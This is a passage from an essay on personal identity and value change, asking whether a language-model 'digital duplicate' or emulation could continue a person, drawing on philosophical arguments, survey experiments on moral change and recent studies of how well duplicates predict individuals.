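Other influences are worrying even though they work entirely through their message. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or bad logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Should the fully informed version of her have read it? She may think of the book as a kind of brainwashing before she reads it, but afterwards she will think it helped her see the truth.

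A strict rule against outside influence would also rule out every ordinary upbringing, since parents shape their children's values for years without asking. And values can change disastrously without anyone manipulating them. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar through the skull of Phineas Gage, a railway worker. He had been mild and responsible, but people who knew him found him impulsive and foul-tempered afterwards.

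Each of these tests gives some evidence, and they fail in different cases, so it is reassuring when they agree. Removing Fred's hatred for Steve passes all of them, because Fred wants it beforehand, still wants it as he grows, would be glad of it afterwards, and has not been tricked. A judge could reasonably insist on all four kinds of evidence before allowing a changed model to take over Fred's life, though advice can meet a lower standard. Requiring all four would exclude some real growth, such as Saul's, but that is safer than accepting a false successor.

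Barrette draws on Nozick's theory of value to argue that a radical change preserves a person to the extent that it makes them more valuable. This test separates the convert to Nazism from Malcolm X, who went from petty crime to leading a movement for black Americans' freedom. Barrette also notes that Malcolm X's early life partly explains what he did later, because he had lived with the injustice he fought. This second point is more useful to a judge, who can check whether the old life helps explain the new values without first deciding whether those values are good. If survival depended on improvement, people who disagreed about politics could also disagree about whether someone had survived a change in values.

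### Too many good advisers

Even if an AI used only changes that count as growth, Fred might still grow into any of many different people, who would want different things.

Carlsmith illustrates the problem by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between microscopic machines. This version can't explain why to anyone with a human brain. He says it is a little like happiness, and when asked whether the patterns are conscious, he thinks the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies. The galaxy-brained version tells him that this would be an absurdly serious mistake, and Carlsmith stipulates that he would agree if he went through the same process. He can't tell whether this version of himself has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

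Carlsmith doesn't think much depends on whether his idealized self is numerically identical with him. It could have authority because of psychological continuity or some other link. He has trouble finding anything that makes one process of improvement the right one. Full information is the most natural candidate, but facts about the world don't settle what to want for its own sake, so a person with every fact would still have conflicting desires to sort out. The order in which he learned things might also affect which values he ended up with.

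We may not be able to identify the right process by asking which one the person already favours. People are often undecided about this too, and it isn't obvious why Fred's opinions about how to reflect should overrule his love of hunting. Using the process he would choose if he were wiser doesn't help, because we would have to know which wiser Fred to ask. Almost any process can produce a Fred who approves of it. For example, someone who brainwashed him into caring only about paperclips could easily make him grateful for it.

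The philosopher David Enoch has questioned why we should idealise at all. Checking a watch's battery makes sense only because the right time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Similarly, it makes sense to want a calm, well-informed adviser if he is trying to find out something that is true independently of him. But if his verdict is what makes a thing good for Fred, it is unclear why a calm verdict should be better than an angry one. Forecasts avoid this problem because an AI that predicts what the living Fred will think in ten years can turn out to be wrong.

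Carlsmith hopes that many of his possible selves would agree on a good deal. If hardly any of them want to spend the universe's resources on eating bricks, he can take that as a strong sign that he shouldn't. Where they disagree, he thinks he has to decide which of them to listen to, and that this decision partly creates the person who holds the resulting values. When a friend was upset that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith replied that the friend was free to reject that self.

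This view is attractive for a living person consulting advisers. It means that until Fred chooses, there may be no answer to whether some distant self would be an improved Fred or an alien. But today's Fred may be unable to understand the candidates, and once he is dead he can't choose at all. If a model is to succeed him, on this view its best claim to do so would come from something he decided while alive, such as an instruction on how far it may change before it stops speaking for him.

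### What is able to grow

Alex Flint, who writes about AI alignment, thinks CEV leaves out the more basic question of what in a person can become wise. In 2022 he complained that nobody has a theory of this.

Flint's simplest example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, a planner and the goal of clean floors. With a map of the whole Earth and a faster planner, it will try to vacuum the Earth, but however long it runs, it will never evaluate whether clean floors are worth pursuing. People sometimes do reassess their goals. For example, someone who has followed a small town's customs for years may come to see that they are useful but not the most important thing in life. Flint thinks wisdom involves this kind of reassessment, and he doesn't know what enables people, but not the vacuum cleaner, to do it.

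Without knowing that, it is hard to say whether a model of Fred contains it. A table showing how often each word in Flint's tweets follows each other word surely does not, and no amount of extrapolation from it would produce wisdom. Flint thinks nobody can say how much richer a model would have to be. He asks a similar question about which feature of the improved person should guide action. CEV is based on the person's desires. Acting on their nighttime dreams would seem foolish, but he thinks CEV's supporters need to explain why desires are the right thing to use.

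Flint's last example is a problem for every test that relies on the person's approval. In it, researchers who believe in astrology build a simulated world in which people can grow wise. They adjust it until it matches what they take to be common sense, so the planets in this world do govern people's lives. A person who lived there for thousands of years would come out believing in astrology, on excellent evidence. He might have agreed to go in and accepted each new belief as he acquired it, and he might be glad of them all afterwards. Nobody meant to deceive him, but his convictions would come from the researchers, and if he based his values on those convictions, the researchers would have shaped his values too.

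Flint argued that asking an AI to work out what we mean by wisdom would not settle this, because the AI would look into our minds and find no clear idea of it there. One reader suggested focusing on ways of changing that are good by people's ordinary standards, but Flint thought this left open where the process should begin and how it should run.

He may be asking for too much. People can tell that a friend has become wiser without a theory of wisdom, just as they could recognise water before chemistry existed. But they learned to do this with human beings who changed over ordinary lifetimes, in a world that nobody had designed for the purpose. That experience is a reasonable guide to Fred at 60 but a poor guide to a model of Fred that has spent three centuries in an environment somebody else built.

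### Experiments on moral change

Strohminger and Nichols (2014) ran five online experiments, reported in *The essential moral self*, to test how American adults respond to changes in someone's moral traits compared with changes in memory, personality, preferences and perception.

In one experiment, 148 people read a story about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident. Each read one of five endings, then rated the statement "The transplant recipient is still Jim" from 1 for complete agreement to 7 for complete disagreement. The average was 2.3 when the operation left Jim's mind unchanged, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, and 3.7 both when he lost the memories of his life and when he lost his desires. It was 4.8 when he lost his moral conscience, which is clearly the largest effect but less than one point beyond the neutral answer of 4.

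In another experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each removed a single trait, and rated the resulting person from 0 per cent (the same person as before) to 100 per cent (completely different). The average rating was 61 per cent for removing moral traits, 52 for other personality traits, 40 for desires, 39 for memories and 38 for perceptual abilities. Ratings for memories varied widely, with 53 for losing cherished memories of time with one's parents but 22 for forgetting one's journeys to work. Participants also rated losing the ability to recognise loved ones at 69 and losing the ability to recognise celebrities at 19, although both are the same kind of disability. Strohminger and Nichols suspect that memory matters to people largely because of its role in their relationships.

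Moral traits also ranked highest when 318 people judged what would move with a soul into a new body. Another 118 people saw pairs of traits and picked the one more likely to survive reincarnation. They picked honesty in 89 per cent of the pairs that included it, and intelligence in 38 per cent of the pairs that included it. These results did not depend on whether people believed in souls or reincarnation.

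Real patients provide a more serious test. For *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) recruited 248 people through online support groups for the friends and families of patients with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages empathy and social behaviour, while Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement, so it served as the comparison. About three-quarters of the participants described a spouse or partner, and most saw the patient every day.

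| Average answer | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| You still know who the patient is (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Depth of the changes (0 = superficial, 100 = fundamental) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Seems like a stranger (1 = not at all, 4 = all the time) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
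| Harm to daily functioning | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The three diseases interfered with daily life to about the same extent, so their general severity does not explain the differences. Strohminger and Nichols then fitted a statistical model to all the patients together. A one standard deviation increase in moral change went with a 0.73 standard deviation increase in perceived identity change. Language problems had a much smaller effect, of 0.15. Memory loss, depression and changes in non-moral personality traits had no measurable effect once the model accounted for the other symptoms.

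This result is striking for a theory like Locke's, but it is weakened by the fact that the same relative rated both the patient's morals and identity. A wife who feels that she has lost her husband may judge his behaviour more harshly, in which case the perceived change in identity partly explains the perceived change in morals. The participants were also volunteers from support groups, who may have found the illness harder to cope with than other families do.

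### Getting better and getting worse

The direction of a moral change seems to affect whether people think it threatens identity. In 2015 Kevin Tobia tested this with two altered versions of Phineas Gage's story. In one, the accident makes a kind man cruel, and in the other it makes a cruel man kind. Participants were more inclined to say that the man was no longer the same person when he had become cruel.

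The data from Strohminger and Nichols are less consistent. In their last experiment, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much various changes would alter "his true self". Becoming racist scored 74 per cent and becoming cruel 71, while becoming generous or honest scored 61. The seven changes plainly for the worse averaged about 65, and the six plainly for the better averaged 59. But in the experiment with the pills, curing someone of a vice such as cowardice or theft averaged 62, and removing a virtue such as empathy averaged 60. Neither list was designed to compare improvement with deterioration, and curing psychopathy is a much bigger change than making someone less polite. Tobia's method is better suited to the question because his two stories describe the same change in opposite directions.

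One explanation for his result is that people believe a person's "true self" is morally good. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) note that adults in earlier experiments described other people's true selves this way. On that assumption, a reformed criminal has become more himself, while a corrupted saint has lost himself. Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* reports that the finding extends to Russians and to Tibetan Buddhists, who explicitly deny that there is a self. It suggests that the belief may be part of a general tendency to think things have hidden essences, since people also attribute good essences to many nonhuman things.

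A recent replication complicates this. *Reply to decision letter #372*, from the replication's peer review, reports that in a sample of about 800, ratings for the "surface self", a more superficial part of the person, averaged 47.4 for morally good changes and 47.6 for bad ones. So even if people credit the true self with improvements, they don't seem to blame the surface self for bad changes.

### Whether the answers are about identity

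Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that much of this research measures how similar people think someone is before and after a change, and does not show that they think one individual has replaced another. The wording of the questions makes it hard to avoid this ambiguity, which Parfit illustrated with billiard balls. For example, someone who says that an old friend's "true self" is 70 per cent different is still talking about the same friend.

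Strohminger and Nichols cite research in which people judge that a partly altered person partly survives, which suggests that the everyday idea of identity may come in degrees. They also asked whether the patient was "still Jim". But people use that phrase loosely too, as Gage's friends presumably did when they said he was "no longer Gage". It would be more telling to ask whether the man after the operation still owns Jim's house, owes Jim's debts and deserves punishment for Jim's crimes. Someone who answered yes to all three would be treating the man as Jim, no matter how little he resembled Jim before the operation.

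Even if everyone surveyed agreed, that would not settle whether Fred survives as a model. If Olson is right that we are animals, most people's intuitions about brain transplants are mistaken, and their intuitions about computer models could be too. Surveys are better evidence about what people care about in one another. In the dementia study, the sense that the patient was no longer the same person statistically accounted for all of the damage the disease did to the relationship. A model with perfect recall but a less sensitive conscience would probably seem like a stranger to Fred's wife. If the model was supposed to carry on his marriage, that would be a serious failure, whatever philosophers decided about its identity.

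The research also gives judges a reason to distrust their own judgment. Earlier studies that Strohminger and Nichols cite found that people's own moral beliefs affect whether they attribute someone's moral change to the true self. If Fred's model comes out of its simulated education opposed to hunting, a vegetarian may think Fred has finally become himself, while a hunter may think the machine has spoiled him. A court could ask both of them. If only people who share the new values call the change growth, their answer depends more on their views about hunting than on what happened to Fred.

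## Testing a present-day imitation of a named person

Nobody can yet emulate Fred's brain, but companies and researchers already build language models that imitate particular people. Such a model is called a digital duplicate, though some writers prefer "digital twin" or "digital doppelgänger". *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges* (Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby, 2025) mentions Sun Kai, who talks every day with an AI avatar of his dead mother. When the original is still alive, a judge can ask the person and the duplicate the same questions, which is impossible with a hypothetical emulation.

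### How people build a duplicate

The builder starts with a general language model, which has learned to predict text from a large amount of human writing. The simplest way to make it imitate one person is to put information about them in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it replies. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave their models each person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters in all. With a larger archive, the builder can let the model search for relevant pages each time it replies.

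Fine-tuning means continuing the model's training on the person's own text. *IMPersona* (2025) combined this with a memory system. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, people who knew the individual chatted with a single partner and judged whether it was human. The paper reports that the best fine-tuned model passed 44 per cent of the time and the best prompted model 25 per cent. Some of the people fooled were close relatives. Fine-tuning on only 500 examples could be enough to beat the prompted models.

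The material for an imitation can come from interviews, writings or records of behaviour. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (Iglesias, Earp and colleagues, 2024) describes services such as HereAfter AI, which interviews customers at length about their memories. The imitation always runs on a general model, which fills gaps in the material with what people tend to say.

### How well duplicates predict answers

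Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a widely used attitudes questionnaire, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. They repeated all of this two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answer twice. The models built from the interviews matched the participants' survey answers 85 per cent as well as the participants reproduced their own answers.

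Park and colleagues have since repeated the test with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compared several kinds of input. They never gave the model the answers it had to predict.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts such as age and race | 60.4% |
| Model given other survey answers | 69.3% |
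| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given both | 72.8% |
| Another model given both, and fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

A score of 72.8 is about 92 per cent of 79.5, but giving the most common answer every time would earn 75 per cent on that scale without any knowledge of the individuals. The interviews and surveys took the model two-thirds of the way from that baseline to the person's own consistency, which is a fairer measure of what they added.

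Adding interviews and surveys did not improve predictions in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for the model with only demographic facts and 0.29 for the model with both interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again.

Peng and colleagues got much weaker results on individuals. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset on about 2,000 Americans. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the first duplicates built from it reached 71.7 per cent accuracy, about 88 per cent of the human retest figure. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to join 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a piece of misinformation, and scored the duplicates by how close their answers were to the person's. Duplicates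 given all 500 answers scored 0.748, those given only demographic facts 0.746, a model that knew nothing about the person 0.734, and random answers 0.629.

The correlation between people and their duplicates averaged only 0.20. Accuracy can be high even when correlation is low, because people agree about so much. If nearly everyone gives a film 4, 5 or 6 out of 7, a model that always predicts 5 will rarely be off by more than one point, but its predictions don't show who loved the film.

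The two research groups disagree less than it appears from their numbers. Peng and colleagues point out that the 2024 study calculated its correlations across the questions for each person, so a model can score well just by knowing which opinions are popular. In the newer test, Park and colleagues checked whether the model was predicting individuals. Given both interview and survey, it agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with a model that had no personal information 64 per cent of the time. Given only demographic facts, it agreed with the person 61 per cent of the time and with the model that had no personal information 75 per cent of the time. Duplicates may do better on attitudes close to what people have already talked about than on unfamiliar tasks, though the two groups also used different models.

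More information does not reliably make a duplicate more individual. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis by Florès of the Twin-2K-500 duplicates, in which accuracy was 0.765 with demographic facts alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers. The sample was too small to rule out an improvement in correlation. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personalities from their writing and found that many models' estimates stayed close to the population average. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception.

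Fooling people is a different achievement again. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, distinguishes resembling a particular person from seeming human in general, and measures resemblance by how well a judge can tell the two apart. If a judge choosing between them is right with frequency a, the judge's advantage is

|2a − 1|,

and a perfect imitation would reduce it to zero. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges were right about GPT-4.5 only 27 per cent of the time, so the advantage was 0.46. The judges had noticed a real difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Similarly, a duplicate that Fred's friends regularly found more like Fred than Fred himself would be a poor copy.

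### Matching the causes of the answers

A duplicate could give all of Fred's answers for reasons that have little to do with Fred. Park and colleagues found that their model sometimes located an answer in the interview and sometimes inferred one. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentioned being enrolled in school, the model could infer that they probably had no supervisor at work. That inference depends partly on what the participant said and partly on what is generally true of students, and it would be wrong about a student with an evening job.

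Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, warn that telling a model someone is 65 may also lead it to assume retirement, poor health and a certain income. Its answers then reflect a typical 65-year-old as well as the actual person. They also tested duplicates on tasks that usually reveal human biases. In one scenario, about 45 per cent of people refuse a vaccine, apparently because they would rather risk harm by doing nothing than by acting. Duplicates running on five different models refused between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent of the time. In another task, seeing an unrelated number tends to influence people's estimates of how many African countries there are. Three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, more than 92 per cent of the time. A correct answer is evidence against the duplicate, because the person would probably have got it wrong.

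Training models to be useful assistants may be part of the problem. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports a finding by Binz and colleagues that assistant models predict human behaviour worse than the raw models they come from. The gap has grown with each generation. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) also cites a finding that models can't play characters who perform worse than they do themselves, which is a problem if the person being imitated is bad at arithmetic.

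A judge can investigate what causes a duplicate's opinions by changing the evidence it is built from. Suppose a duplicate of Fred disapproves of lending money to relatives. The judge could remove every message about the loan that Fred's brother never repaid, rebuild the duplicate and ask again. If it still disapproves just as firmly, its opinion probably comes from elsewhere in the archive or from other people's writing.

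Brunet suspects that having to live with the consequences of one's actions is a cause of behaviour that will be especially hard to copy. People keep promises and take care partly for this reason, whereas an operator can reset a duplicate to last week's version. If the duplicate has information that it can be reset and behaves accordingly, Brunet expects a spouse to notice eventually, even if a stranger wouldn't. This conjecture would be wrong if models could easily imitate the behaviour of someone with something to lose.

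### An adviser with two models of its user

A model of a person might help that person change. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) proposes an adviser that keeps one model of the user as she is now and another of her aspirational self, the person she would like to be. It builds both models from what she says about herself and from records such as her online activity. If she hopes to become a strict vegetarian and a host offers her a meat dish, the adviser recommends whatever it predicts will bring her closer to that goal. It tells her what she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wished to be, not that eating meat is wrong. That condition is very close to one that Yudkowsky sets for extrapolating a volition.

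She may reply that she doesn't recognise these aspirations. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, or she may have changed her mind. She may also still believe in vegetarianism and be making excuses because dinner smells good. Saying she never held the value suggests a misunderstanding, and saying she no longer holds it suggests a change of mind, but she could say either as an excuse.

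Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can "chase the horizon" by adopting whatever aspirations the user reports today, but then it will accept her excuses. Or it can "drop anchor" and hold her to the values she started with, but then it will treat a genuine conversion as a lapse. He thinks the adviser should by default support the values she endorses on reflection, while allowing other values to replace them. Huckleberry Finn, for example, believes he is doing wrong when he helps Jim escape from slavery, and an adviser that always supported his considered opinion would have told him to turn Jim in.

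Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons. The adviser might ask the user whether she used to hold the view, how she felt about its recommendation, and whether she has lived up to equally demanding standards before. A large, sudden and unexplained change needs more support than a small one with an obvious motive. She has to show that her values have changed, not that the new ones are better. If the evidence is unclear, the adviser leaves its models as they are.

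The user can't personalise the adviser's theory of how values change. Otherwise the adviser could use the theory to approve a revision that abolished it, leaving no basis for the approval.

This is better than asking for approval at every step, because the adviser can remind the user where she began. But it favours people who are good at explaining themselves, and someone who has had a sudden religious conversion, as Saul did, might have trouble justifying it. Lang also notes that users may defer to a machine that seems to know them better than they know themselves, so that a false description of them comes true. He suggests that the adviser should by default try to influence users as little as possible, and points out that friends and advertisers already influence our values. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because the adviser keeps a record of who the user is supposed to become,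 and few friends do.

Co-reasoning also needs a living user. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects that a personalised model tries "to predict what the agent must decide". Lang agrees that the user must make the decision herself, and his adviser leaves it to her. After her death, the adviser would still have both models, but she could no longer reject them.

### Does a duplicate preserve anything that matters?

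Iglesias and colleagues ask whether duplicates could provide some of what people want from a longer life. They assume that language models have no experiences, so a duplicate cannot give anyone more life to enjoy. They think it might still help people leave a legacy or look after those they love.

Their main example is a novelist with Alzheimer's disease who has written 80 per cent of her last book. She fine-tunes a model on all her work and writes a detailed outline of the ending. After her death, her spouse runs the model, which produces a final fifth she would have approved of. Iglesias and colleagues think it seems right to say that she finished the novel through her duplicate, though finishing it herself would have been better.

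Iglesias and colleagues call her link to the duplicate Relation-D. It is like Parfit's Relation R, except that the duplicate has no experiences. To test whether Relation-D gives anyone a selfish reason to care about a duplicate, they start with two cases from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. In the first, a soldier can go on a fatal mission himself or send an exact living replica, and most people would send the replica. In the second, a nuclear missile is about to hit the Pentagon, and most people who work there would rather have a replica of themselves made in Alaska than leave nothing behind. Iglesias and colleagues then suppose that the replicating machine is broken, and that the only alternative is a machine that makes a language-model duplicate from everything you have written or said. They ask whether you would have any reason, for your own sake, to use it.

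They tentatively rank concern for a duplicate third, after concern for someone with your continuing brain and for a conscious replica. They limit this third kind of concern to aims that can succeed without anyone experiencing the success, such as finishing a novel. All three relations come in degrees, so they think a strong link to a duplicate could sometimes matter more than a very weak link to your future self. The novelist might reasonably spend her last lucid months training the duplicate instead of rushing the book.

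Several commentaries in the *American Journal of Bioethics* disagree. Lazaridis (2025) argues in *Digital Doppelgängers* that duplicates will matter when they are conscious. *Who Achieves What?* (2025) finds that even the supposedly objective goods have a subjective side. *The Authenticity Requirement* (2025) argues that using duplicates to pursue legacy or relationships can defeat the purpose. For example, a daughter may treasure a birthday letter that her mother wrote in advance but feel differently about one that a model composed.

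The novelist's case supports a weaker conclusion than survival. A good ghostwriter could have finished the book from her outline, so the duplicate satisfies only Parfit's derivative concern and does not relieve the dread of death. Someone might press the button for their children's sake without believing that any part of themselves would survive.

Zohny (2025), in *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy*, asks who would control the duplicates of the dead. Duplicates could be exploited indefinitely, and he thinks this could change people's answers to the thought experiments. Someone might not press the button, for example, if they expected a company to use the duplicate for sales work for the next century. Häyry and Sukenick (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers Cannot Be Ethically Created*, reject creating such duplicates at all. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers,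 Human Relationships, and Practical Identity*, examine how a relationship with a duplicate could alter the user's values and concerns.

In *I Contain Multitudes*, D'Alessandro, Ford and Yankoski expect each person to have several duplicates. A family would want one that remembers private moments, while a museum would want one that can't reveal them. Historians might want an archive they can question, and a business partner might want a duplicate that knows only the work. D'Alessandro and colleagues ask which of these "personlike fragments" would be most us. Parfit's answer would presumably depend on the psychological links each duplicate kept to the original person, and the business version might keep very few.

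### Can a character survive a change of model?

One can ask whether a duplicate of Fred persists from one reply to the next before asking whether it continues Fred. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that the lasting companion people seem to meet in a chatbot is an illusion. Data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might each produce one of three successive replies, connected only by a written record of the conversation. Birch compares this to a doctor taking over a colleague's patient with only the clinical notes as a guide.

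In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that the comparison fails when copies of the same model produce the responses. A second doctor with exactly the same memories and dispositions as the first would presumably be psychologically continuous with him.

When the replies come from different models, they think the character exists in the conversation, where the user and the model each keep track of what the other believes and wants. They argue that Birch is looking for it in the wrong place. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they suggest that something has a mind if attributing beliefs and desires to it is the best practical way to predict what it will do. Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, fails this test because two castaways would have no reason to agree about what Wilson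 wants. Two users of a chatbot, however, can make predictions about its character and see who was right.

A queen in a game of *Dungeons & Dragons* fails too, because one can predict her behaviour from the mind of the person playing her without supposing that she has a mind of her own. Keeling and Street don't think a language model has a unified mind that could explain its characters in this way. They conclude it is plausible that the characters have minds, and that a character can continue if the next model plays it well enough. A character can survive gradual drift in its personality, but a prompt that suddenly transforms it may replace it with another character. They do not claim to have proved Dennett's theory, and they leave open whether characters are conscious.

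One of Keeling and Street's examples, the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, suggests a limit to their argument. The role of Roberts continues as a series of men take over it and the name, but a wife of the first Roberts would not accept the second as her husband. Keeling and Street could also be right about the character without supporting a duplicate's claim to be Fred. A character that has stayed the same since its launch is a continuer of the character at launch, but the character at launch would still need to be a continuer of Fred.

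### A duplicate made from twenty years of email

Ruth, an invented example, is 58 and healthy, and runs a small surveying firm. A company fine-tunes a language model on all the email she has sent in the last twenty years, lets the model search the archive, and calls the result "Ruth".

The duplicate probably does not contain a person. It runs a general text predictor that has learned how Ruth writes, and it represents her way of thinking only as far as her messages show it. If Keeling and Street are right, a conversation with the duplicate may involve a character with beliefs and intentions. That is a reason to keep asking questions, but not a good reason for Ruth to rely on the duplicate for her survival.

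Too few links connect it to her. On the earlier invented scale, Ruth has 10,000 features, and strong connectedness needs 5,000. Suppose that her email settles 3,000 of them, each in a single message, and that these messages are spread evenly over the twenty years. Ruth has changed since she wrote the older ones. At the rate of change used before, about 71 per cent of those features still hold on average, which leaves

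3,000 × 0.71 = 2,130.

The other 870 are true of a younger Ruth. The duplicate might combine the political opinions she had at 40 with the bad knee she has now, and so not match Ruth at any age. Giving more weight to recent messages would help, but would leave the builder with less evidence.

The 2,130 links have a reliable cause, so they count under the wide version of Parfit's criterion but not under the narrow one. Much of the rest of the duplicate comes from other people's writing and from the training that made the model a helpful assistant. That part adds no links to Ruth, even where it happens to fit her.

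The company did not need intermediate stages to imitate Ruth as she is today, but it would need them to offer her "Ruth at 80". The model could produce a fluent account of the next 22 years, but nobody would have lived them. As Brunet puts it, one can copy a state, but copying a trajectory in progress creates a fork. If the duplicate remembers its conversations, it may go through real changes of its own, but these belong to a separate history.

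Ruth herself has a better claim to be Ruth than the imitation does, on any theory that compares candidates. There may also be many duplicates. If her daughter and her business partner each open a conversation, the two characters will draw on the same archive but share nothing that happens afterwards.

Values are the hardest to check, because work email shows how Ruth presents herself to clients but may not show what she does when honesty could hurt her. Park and colleagues' results on economic games are a warning, since two hours of interview did not help their model predict choices involving real money. A judge could ask Ruth and the duplicate whether they would report an old surveying mistake that might lose the firm its largest client, and compare the answers with what Ruth has done in similar situations. The judge would need to repeat the comparison whenever the company changed the underlying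 model, because an update could make the duplicate more forgiving or less candid, which would be substitution even if nobody intended it.

None of these failures of identity matters for forecasting. The company could build a version from the first nineteen years of Ruth's email and test whether it predicts the twentieth better than a model given only her age and occupation. If the duplicate is clearly more accurate, her office can use it to predict which supplier she will choose or how she will answer a routine complaint. The office should not assume that the duplicate would predict her reaction to a bereavement as accurately.

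The imitation could also be a useful adviser, within limits. It can remind Ruth that she swore twelve years ago never to take on another business partner, and show her the message. Her archive probably contains much less about the person she hopes to become, so she would have to supply that herself and argue with the adviser about it, as Lang recommends. She should remain free to ignore its advice.

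As a proxy, the duplicate should provide evidence and leave the decision to somebody else. If Ruth were unconscious and needed a risky operation, her daughter could use the duplicate to find what Ruth wrote during her own father's last illness. Those messages would be better evidence than the duplicate's opinion, because the family and doctors could read them and judge how well they applied. The duplicate's agreement to the operation would not be Ruth's consent. Ruth could authorise the duplicate in advance to approve small invoices, but its authority would come from her instruction, not from any claim to be her.

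The imitation should not replace Ruth after her death, either by running the firm as her or by telling her daughter that her mother is still there. It could still finish a report from her notes, as the novelist's model finished the book, if everyone knew it was an imitation. Brunet describes a "delegate", a partial copy with a limited task and a fixed lifespan, which leaves a short record when it ends. Ruth could reasonably leave a delegate to her business partner, with instructions to switch it off when the last job is done.
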